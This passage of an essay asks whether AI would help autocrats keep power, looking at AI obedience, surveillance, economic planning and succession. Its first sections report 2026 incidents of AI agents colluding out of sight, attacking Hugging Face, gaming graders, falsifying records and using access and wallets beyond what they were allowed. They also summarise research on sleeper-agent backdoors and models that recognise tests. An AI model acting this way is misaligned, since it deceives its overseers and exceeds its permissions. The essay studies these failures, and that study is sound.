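Replacing generals with machines makes a ruler safer only if the machines obey him. They might obey him reliably, obey another party, or not reliably obey anyone. That other party could be their developer, an intruder who had broken into them, or a plotter who had given them a hidden instruction during training. A foreign supplier could stop selling a ruler chips, and if it also built the AI that ran his army, its engineers might be able to change whose orders the army followed.

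### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-documented failure of obedience so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board of their own, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

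Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They could pass only by cheating, so they worked together to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how that program worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. METR quotes one agent that judged the plan malicious and refused to take part.

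A ruler might worry more about how well the agents organised the attack than about the attack itself. A general who plots a coup has to find accomplices one at a time, and any of them might betray him. These agents found hundreds within days. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records METR checked contained small falsifications.

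Still, the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. They behaved more like officials who falsify figures to meet a quota than like officers planning a coup. Even that could be dangerous for a ruler, since an army that would do anything to win a border skirmish might start a war he did not want. METR's account also has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading.

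By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, even though its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it. The AI system that graded the hospital task did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, and in October an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on its own findings. A ruler who relied on AI to watch other AI might not learn of a problem until long after he could have stopped it.

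OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking test by a British government institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blames weak security, its models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

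That 21% failure rate is weak evidence about everyday use, because the institute was testing hacking with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million records, which found only four cases of Claude breaking into outside systems. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, so it may have been mistaken rather than disobedient. But the search may have missed other cases, since Claude did much of the searching itself and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. Even a very low average failure rate would not reassure a ruler much if the failures were concentrated in the high-pressure tasks for which he most needed obedience.

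Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", though their review was brief and relied on what Anthropic had written. If they are right, the low rating should give a ruler little reassurance, because any AI that could replace his army would be far more capable than the models they assessed.

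Reliable obedience may still be possible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's agents cheated because automated graders had rewarded undetected cheating earlier in their training. If so, better grading might fix much of the problem. METR wants outside researchers to be able to check such explanations, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

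### Machines that obey someone else

An AI system can threaten the ruler who uses it by obeying someone else. Davidson and colleagues warned that the head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and experiments suggest that such loyalty could be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023, and to add weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour from the largest models, and one form of training taught them to conceal it better.

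Finding an AI system's hidden goal may depend on how much of the system an inspector can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could use the model but could not look inside it or search its training data. A government that rented its AI from a company would have much the same limited access as the fourth team.

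Governments already worry about their suppliers' influence. Anthropic asked the US government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

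The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This argument does not depend on the company ever having tampered with them. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute also shows that people can disagree about what counts as disloyalty. A model that refuses to help with mass surveillance protects citizens from their government, but to the government it seems to be taking orders from someone else.

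A government could avoid some of this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer could not alter that copy afterwards, but it would still contain any hidden instructions from its training. Training a model from scratch would be safer, though few countries could build one as good as the best. The ruler would also have to trust his own engineers, who might betray him just as officers might, though there would be far fewer of them.

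### Could a machine be more dependable than an official?

The legal scholar Scott Veitch doubts that rulers could rely on AI, which is one reason *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that authoritarian states will become less secure. He says such states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour as well as fear. In his view, an AI agent can only imitate these virtues, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty. He also argues that a regime could not keep its AI safely inside its borders, because foreign hackers and hostile AI agents could reach it from anywhere.

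A ruler needs his AI systems to obey him, whether or not they feel loyal. He cannot know what his generals feel either, and many rulers have learned too late that a general was only pretending to be loyal. Jan Kulveit and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. Punishing an AI might be pointless, but its owner could retrain or delete it.

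A ruler could also test an AI's loyalty by running copies of it through thousands of simulated coups, which he could not do with a general. If the copies obeyed in all of 10,000 simulated crises, the chance of disobedience would be below about 3 in 10,000 per crisis, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the ruler faced ten real crises a year and a single failure would remove him from power, the hazard from disobedience would be at most 0.003 a year, about a sixth of the rate at which elites removed Chinese emperors.

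That figure holds only if the tests resemble real crises and the AI cannot tell the two apart. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its *Risk Report*, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Even a large number of tests would also miss a hidden instruction to change sides on a particular signal if none of them included that signal.

Another drawback of copying is that copies tend to fail together. If each of 1,000 human soldiers has an independent 1% chance of refusing an order, about ten will refuse, and the ruler can probably manage without them. If 1,000 robots run the same model, and the order has a 1% chance of exposing a flaw that makes the model refuse, there is a 1% chance that the whole army refuses. Over 100 such orders, the chance of this happening at least once is about 63%. A ruler could reduce the risk by using models from several developers, but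 he would then have to trust more developers.

Inspection also has a mixed record so far. Investigators of the 2026 incidents could read the agents' reasoning almost step by step, which nobody can do with a disloyal officer. They learned a great deal about why the agents had misbehaved, but often only months later. For now, the evidence supports Veitch's doubts. His argument is weaker as a long-run forecast, because engineers might eventually build machines that are dependable without feeling loyalty.

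### Leaders who lose influence while their machines obey

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how rulers could lose power even if every AI system obeys its orders. The paper argues that people influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also through the work that institutions need from them. The need for workers can matter even in an autocracy. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers while they were dictatorships, and the paper credits investment in education and the rule of law with helping to turn them into democracies about two generations later.

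If AI did the work, citizens would lose influence first, which would make their rulers more secure. But leaders would be under pressure to hand over their own decisions, because a government that waited for human judgement could fall behind one that did not. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. They would probably need more AI to check the answers. Even if each system followed its instructions, the government as a whole could drift away from what anyone wanted, until its main decisions had little to do with citizens "and even politicians". A leader could then stay in office for decades without holding a dominant position, like a child emperor whose regents make the decisions.

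This argument depends heavily on competition. A ruler with no serious rivals could make decisions slowly, keep human advisers and reject proposals he did not understand. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while governments still needed many people, both citizens and leaders would keep some of their influence. A leader with reliable AI could also order it to warn him when he was losing control, though he would have to understand the warning and be willing to act on it.

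### What this means for how long rulers last

If AI remains unreliable and rulers recognise this, they will keep human soldiers and officials, and will go on losing power to them at roughly the old rate. But rivalry might push rulers to automate despite the danger. Suppose automation added a 0.5% chance each year of AI systems taking power from humans altogether. With that added risk, the average reign of a Chinese emperor would have fallen only from 14.4 years to 13.4, so an individual ruler might think the risk worth taking. Over a century, however, the chance of human rule ending would be 39%.

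If a ruler's AI systems obey someone else, he will keep his position for as long as that person finds him useful, which could be a long time. Japan's emperors kept their throne for centuries while shoguns governed in their name. The developer or plotter who controlled the systems would hold the real power, and might be harder to remove than the ruler had been. Power would change hands, perhaps suddenly, without becoming any less concentrated.

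Reliable obedience would help rulers most, but it would not keep them in power indefinitely. Elites, relatives and rebels account for 114 of the 282 exits in Wang's data, or 40%. If obedient machines had prevented all of these, the average reign would have risen from 14.4 years to about 24, and nine out of ten of the remaining exits would have been natural deaths. Modern dictators would gain more, since coups cause about two thirds of their forced exits. The machines would have to obey the ruler himself, because if they obeyed whoever held his office or his passwords, anyone who took either would command them.

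## Whether AI cures rulers' lack of reliable information

A ruler whose machines obeyed him perfectly would still have to decide what to do with them, and rulers have often known too little to decide well. They do not know which subjects and officials are disloyal, because disloyal people hide it. They also know little about the economy and the provinces, partly because there is too much for anyone to take in and partly because the officials who report on them have reasons to lie. AI could reduce both kinds of ignorance, but not equally.

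### Why rulers cannot tell who is loyal

The more people fear a ruler, the less truth they tell him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this form of the problem the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who imprisons his critics soon hears only praise from loyal and disloyal people alike, so when he pays people to support him, he cannot tell whether he has paid them enough.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, used the same habit of concealment to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike a regime weigh that dislike against the danger of showing it, and the danger falls as more people protest. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she will join.

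Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. Nobody else will join a single protester, so the protest stops there. But if one of the people with a threshold of 2 loses a job and their threshold falls to 1, that person joins the first protester. The two of them bring in the other person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting.

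The group's average threshold fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, a change that an opinion poll would probably miss even if everyone answered honestly. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and nearly 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million, but the regime still lost control within weeks in the autumn of 1989. Kuran cites a survey from a few months later in which only 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected such a revolution.

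### If the ruler could see the thresholds

A ruler who could see all ten thresholds could prevent the revolution by acting on just one person. He could find a new job for the person who had lost one, which would raise that person's threshold back to 2, or he could arrest the person with a threshold of 0. A ruler who could not see the thresholds would have to spend money on everyone or frighten everyone.

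*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) builds a theory of digital surveillance on this difference. Dictators who cannot identify their most determined opponents provide welfare and public services to the whole population, so that moderate critics have less reason to join a protest. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, they become easier to arrest. Better information should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

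Arrests can also backfire. Suppose the ruler mistakenly arrests the person with a threshold of 5. If nothing else changed, the protest would stop at five people. But if the arrest angered the other nine enough to lower their thresholds by one each (anyone already at 0 would stay there), all nine would protest. The same would happen if he arrested the right person and the news angered everyone else as much. Xu notes that governments have a reason to keep such arrests quiet.

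Software that tries to identify potential protesters in a large population would make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are ready to start a protest, and the software classifies 99% of people correctly. It would flag 990 of the 1,000, along with 9,990 people who were not ready to start one. A person's threshold for protesting is also much harder to observe than a face or a message, and people may not know what they would do in a crowd until they are in one.

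### What surveillance has done in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They matched 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with the contracts that local police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. Agencies bought more of the software in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest and where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading.

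The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. When there is unrest elsewhere in the country, local weather such as rain and thunder affects whether people in a particular prefecture, the level of government below a province, also protest. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where security agencies had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect by about a quarter. Where agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

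The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. The researchers also say they do not believe that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. But they found two other effects that could matter more over time. Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Security contracts awarded after periods of unrest also helped fund better tools, as the companies that won them produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including software for private customers.

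Xu studied an earlier system, the Golden Shield Project, which linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and roughly 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Counties in the early prefectures spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare spending grew more slowly than elsewhere.

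The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. On average, police in each pilot area arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than police elsewhere. That is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 for all counties, but it amounts to only about 63 extra arrests a year across all the pilot areas. The records of political prisoners are incomplete. By 2017 the gap between pilot areas and the rest had closed, and Xu could not tell whether police had run out of dissidents to arrest or dissidents had learned to hide. If dissidents had learned to hide, surveillance had begun to recreate the dictator's dilemma.

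Citizens can use new technology too, for example to find out how many others share their views. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights (2021)* analyses a game-theoretic model that includes both this benefit and the government's use of technology to prevent protests. Its results suggest that new technology may still strengthen authoritarian control.

### More recent systems

Evidence on newer systems is mostly about how governments use them, and much less about whether they work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the development and use of six AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In both democracies and autocracies, it found that governments pooled administrative records for law enforcement or political punishment, and that staff ignored rules meant to keep humans in control.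 Mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected if nobody checks the output. The study relies on public information about secretive programmes, and it does not measure whether any of them made a government safer.

One of the six, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China's Xinjiang region, suggests that more data does not always make repression more precise. According to a bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training". A government willing to detain people on that scale does not need to know who is really disloyal, but it gives up the cheap, quiet repression that Xu's theory describes.

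Even this did not prevent sudden protests. On 25 November 2022, the day after a fire in an apartment block killed ten people, residents of Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, marched against a long Covid lockdown. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities within days. Surveillance was more useful for finding protesters afterwards than for predicting the protests. Police used phone data to trace people who had taken part, which may have discouraged them from trying again, but the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions less than two weeks after the Urumqi march.

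### Finding disloyal insiders

All this evidence concerns ordinary citizens, whose revolts bring down few regimes. To make a large difference, AI would have to help rulers identify the officers and officials who plan coups.

AI could probably give rulers reliable information about plots that need many people. In the invented example of the plotting generals, a plot with 50 accomplices had an 8% chance of staying secret. If AI monitoring of phones, meetings and bank accounts cut each accomplice's chance of keeping the secret from 95% to 85%, the plot's chance would fall to about 3 in 10,000. A plot that needed only five accomplices would still have a 44% chance, down from 77%. Surveillance would help least against the small plots that automated armies might make possible.

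The people who run the surveillance could also use it against the ruler. In 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. An AI that reported only to the ruler would reduce this danger if it were loyal to him.

Information is also useless to a ruler who does not act on it. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, had insulted Russia's military leaders in public for months before he sent his troops towards Moscow in June 2023. President Vladimir Putin could learn that Prigozhin was angry without AI, but he still had to decide whether a useful commander had become too dangerous to keep.

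### Whether one authority could run an economy

Rulers also need economic information that spying on people does not provide, such as how much steel a factory needs. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange argued that a central planning board could run an economy by setting prices, then raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that the board could never collect the information it needed. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which ship will sail half-empty next week or which warehouse has spare stock. The people who have this knowledge often cannot put it into words, and it would be out of date by the time they reported it.

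Market prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI would weaken this case in two ways. AI can turn some of what people know from experience into data that a company's headquarters can copy, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers. It can also process far more of that data than any group of managers could.

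Their model compares two ways of running a company with N local managers. Headquarters can own all of the assets, such as shops and equipment, or each manager can own the local ones. Central control helps because headquarters can coordinate the managers, which multiplies the value of their extra effort by λ. Local control helps because managers work harder when they could keep some of the benefit without headquarters. The share they could keep is α. If headquarters can process information about only K of the N sites, and the managers are alike, central control is certain to be better when

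λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

In a company with 100 sites and an α of 0.2, the condition requires coordination to make effort about six times as valuable if headquarters can follow only 20 sites, but only about 1.2 times as valuable if AI lets it follow all 100. The result in this example depends strongly on processing capacity, although central control can be better even when the condition does not hold.

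Some companies moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to instruct its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people on the spot may still do better in rare situations with little data, when conditions change quickly, or when a distant computer would respond too slowly. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

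AI could also move information away from the center. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their paper, Goldfarb points out that much of a café chain's expertise in marketing and supply is already at headquarters. AI could give that expertise to the owner of a single café, who would then need the chain less. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of decisions inside a company can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

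### The reply from Hayek's defenders

Walmart can plan centrally partly because it buys and sells at prices it does not control. It can tell from those prices when a shirt costs more to stock than customers will pay. A planner who owned every shop and factory would have no outside prices to learn from. The economist Sinclair Davidson makes this argument in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024) and concludes that AI does not make central planning more viable for a country or for a company cut off from markets. In his view, AI can gather information, but some knowledge exists only in the situation where a person has to act.

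Other defenders of Hayek emphasise knowledge that nobody has yet. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that more computing power cannot replace the process by which competing businesses discover what works. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's market research suggested that people did not want a tape player that could not record, but the company's co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. Customers did not know they wanted it until it existed, so a planner could not have discovered the demand by surveying them.

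The Walkman is good evidence that a planner cannot learn everything from existing data, but weaker evidence that AI could never think of such a product. AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics, so it can discover things nobody knew. But a computer can check a proof, while the only sure way to find out whether people will buy a new product is to offer it to them. An AI planner could run such trials itself, perhaps thousands at once. It would then need to let many projects compete and close the ones that failed, which would reproduce part of a market inside the plan.

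Nobody has properly tested whether AI cures rulers' lack of reliable information. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning (2026)* compares central and decentralised planning methods in a computer simulation, but the simulated economy has a fixed set of production methods. According to the paper, the planning methods also do not yet have to solve the same discovery problem.

A ruler can stay in power without planning the economy, so he does not have to settle the argument. China's government leaves most prices to the market while it directs credit, owns large companies and collects data on the rest. A ruler who did the same could use AI to spot a bank failure or a food shortage early and still rely on prices for everything else. That would make a crisis less likely to bring him down. If he also tried to replace the market, and Hayek's defenders were right, his economy would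 grow more slowly than those of foreign rivals that had kept their markets, and his regime would be more likely to fall.

### Data from people who fear the state

A model can be no more accurate than its data, and fear makes that data less accurate. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warned in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could reinforce a dictator's mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts described in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) how censorship and repression shape the data from which AI learns.

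Suppose 30% of the people in a province oppose the ruler, and one in ten of those opponents says so online. The ruler's software finds open opposition from 3% of the population, and he arrests some of these open opponents. The arrests raise true opposition to 40%, but now only one opponent in twenty says so online. The software finds 2%, so the arrests appear to have worked. Collecting ten times as many messages would measure open opposition more precisely, but it would not show that total opposition had risen.

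Yang and Roberts had already found this kind of distortion in real training data in 2021, when they compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with the same kind of software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The software placed "democracy" closer to words such as "stability" when trained on Wikipedia and closer to words such as "chaos" when trained on Baidu Baike. A ruler who used the Baidu version to measure public opinion would get results partly shaped by his own censorship.

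Officials distort data too. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, they reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes when it was about 200 million. The state took grain from the countryside as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their lights at night. He estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

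A ruler might also use Martínez's method to get around his officials, since a provincial governor cannot easily fake satellite data. China has already bypassed officials with automatic air pollution monitors. When these replaced manual reporting, reported levels of one major pollutant jumped by 35% and stayed there, according to a 2022 study by Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Officials had apparently been hiding about a quarter of the pollutant. Some officials in Xi'an then blocked the monitors' air intakes with cotton, but they were caught and convicted.

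AI is likely to help rulers learn more about harvests, factories and pollution, which sensors can measure directly, than about what people think of the government. Purchases, travel and private messages could still reveal some opinions that people would not express in public, but they would reveal less once people knew the state was watching.

An AI adviser would have no career or family to protect, so it could give a ruler bad news that a minister would be afraid to deliver. Current systems do not always do this. China requires public chatbots to follow the government's political line. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre may be biased because it works for a rival government, but anyone can check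 for censorship by asking the models about the Tiananmen Square massacre. China's leaders could use an uncensored model in private if they wanted candid advice.

Training an AI to please its users can produce flattery, just as fear does in human advisers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because the model had become too eager to agree with users. During training, the company had given too much weight to whether users liked the model's answers. A ruler who retrained his AI adviser whenever it annoyed him would have the same problem. Stalin dismissed many warnings from his own spies in the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. If the warnings had come from an AI, he could have trained it to stop giving them.

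A more careful ruler could reward an AI for accurate forecasts instead of answers he liked. That would work for harvests and tax receipts, which have new results every year. It would work much less well for revolutions and coups, because a ruler rarely stays in power through enough of them to judge the forecasts.

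## Whether AI solves the problem of succession

A ruler with loyal machines and good information would still die, and the people around him would start preparing for it long before. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe, the 93-year-old president of Zimbabwe, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently to let his wife succeed him. Just over a week later the army put Mugabe under house arrest. By the end of the month Mnangagwa was president, and their party had stayed in power throughout.

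### Why naming an heir is dangerous

A ruler who names an heir gives one person both a reason to want him gone and the standing to replace him. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. A ruler who names nobody avoids creating that rival, but his supporters then expect a struggle when he dies, and one of them may try to seize power early, before the others can. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) calls this the coordination problem.

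In the game-theory model of *Last step to the throne*, conflict between a ruler and his heir is most likely in the middle of their relationship. The ruler grows less tolerant of the heir as the heir gains power, but has less reason to replace him once his own death is near. If the ruler did not age, this calmer last stage would never come.

Tullock thought the best heir was the ruler's eldest son, because he is young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. In others, the elite elected the king, usually from the royal family, or the throne passed to the king's eldest brother. The last column of the table divides the share of kings who lost the throne to domestic rivals by the average length of a reign.

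| Who inherited | Monarchs | Lost throne to domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years | 0.7 |
| Winner of an election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years | 4.0 |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years | 6.3 |

Kings were least safe when a brother was next in line, even though everyone knew who the heir was. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that an heir close to the ruler's age is more dangerous to him than having no clear heir.

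Kokkonen and Sundell found that the risk of deposition was about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, even when they compared periods within the same state. They made this comparison because primogeniture itself might have done little if only kings who were already strong could introduce it. They also found that kings succeeded by their brothers were at least four times as likely to have lost the throne to rivals as kings succeeded by their sons. This is weaker evidence, because rebels who overthrow a king have good reason to keep his son off the throne.

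Eldest sons were often poor rulers, but Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* argues that uncertainty about the succession was worse, because it could lead to civil war. Primogeniture seems to have made kings more vulnerable to foreign enemies for the first two or three centuries, and less vulnerable after that. All eleven states that never adopted it had lost their independence by 1801, nine of them to conquest. Of the nineteen that practised it throughout, ten survived and foreign armies conquered only one.

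Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* quotes a study by Kokkonen and Sundell of 28 states over 800 years. They found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, though less so under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherited.

### Heirs without crowns

Most modern dictators have no royal rules of succession. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, studied 258 dictators who were not monarchs and found 22 cases in which a son might have taken over. In seven of these, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of the seven groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other fifteen, the party predated the ruler's time in power, and only three sons succeeded. Supporters who have never chosen a leader may prefer the son to an open fight, whereas a party that has already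 chosen one can choose another.

Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, puts more weight on constitutions. African autocracies that formally named the vice-president as successor were more likely to hand over power peacefully. Meng argues that a vice-president has his own resources, which deter other factions from challenging him, and that naming a successor without a power base does not work. Meng thinks a good succession rule reduces the threat of a coup, but a vice-president's resources can also help him against the president. In Zimbabwe, the vice-president's friends in the army removed the president who had dismissed him.

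Rulers were still avoiding an open succession in 2025. Nicaragua changed its constitution to make President Daniel Ortega's wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president. Faure Gnassingbé, whom Togo's army had installed when his father died in 2005, moved to a new post with no term limits. Cameroon's Constitutional Council declared that Paul Biya, aged 92, had won another seven years in office.

### What happens when a dictator dies

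In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) examined all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They summarise the results in *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority. The regime was still in place the following year in 87% of cases and after five years in 76%. When dictators left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, 43% of regimes survived to the following year and 32% for five years.

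That comparison makes natural deaths look safer than they are, because coups and revolts are often how a regime ends. An ordinary year is a better benchmark. The median autocracy in the data of Geddes and colleagues lasted 14 years, which implies a risk of about 5% a year. A dictator's death led to the end of the regime by the following year in 13% of cases, more than double the usual risk. Over five years, though, 24% of the regimes fell, compared with about 22% expected at the ordinary rate. A leader's death may therefore hasten some collapses without causing many more.

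Regimes whose leaders died in office were probably already stronger than average, so a leader's death may do more damage than this suggests. These dictators had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Their supporters had never removed them, and could protect their privileges by agreeing quickly on a successor. Where power was highly personal, with no strong party or military behind the ruler, 22% of regimes collapsed, compared with 6% elsewhere. Most of the regimes that collapsed were replaced by another autocracy.

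Leaders' deaths can change a country's policies even if the regime survives. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 leaders who died in office naturally or by accident. The state of the economy does not determine the date of such a death, so a lasting change in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it. If leaders did not matter, these changes would vary about as much as changes at other times. Their variance was 31% higher, a ratio J of 1.312, which gives an estimate of how much leaders matter:

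θ = σ√((J − 1)/T) = 6.0 × √(0.312/5) ≈ 1.5

Here σ is the normal variation in yearly growth, in percentage points, and T is the number of years on each side of the death. If one leader's quality is unrelated to the next's, replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better would raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The figure for autocrats was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for democratic leaders.

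Growth was about as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, but other countries grew more slowly under the new leader. Inflation also changed significantly after autocrats died.

This helps reconcile Caplan's claim that succession drove ideological change in the Soviet Union and China with the finding that regimes usually survive. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. The Communist Party still stayed in power for another 38 years. Uzbekistan followed a similar course on a smaller scale. When President Islam Karimov died in 2016, his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over smoothly, then freed some political prisoners and floated the currency.

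Jones and Olken's results raise one difficulty for Caplan. They found no effect of leaders on growth in autocracies with political parties, and both of Caplan's examples had powerful parties. The two countries may have been unusual, or there may have been too few leaders' deaths to show the effect. Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, argues that the struggles after Stalin and Mao were less about competing visions than about settling scores. If so, policies could still have changed, but the winners would not have won because of their policies.

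If AI prevented leaders from dying, then, it would probably do more to stop changes of policy than changes of regime.

### How long dictators would rule if they did not age

Dictators are already about ten years older on average than in 1950. *The Case Against Eternal Life* (Nyrup) finds that longer lives and better ways of staying in power explain this better than a later start in office. It also links older dictators to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. In September 2025, at a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. AI might speed up the medical research needed to live that long.

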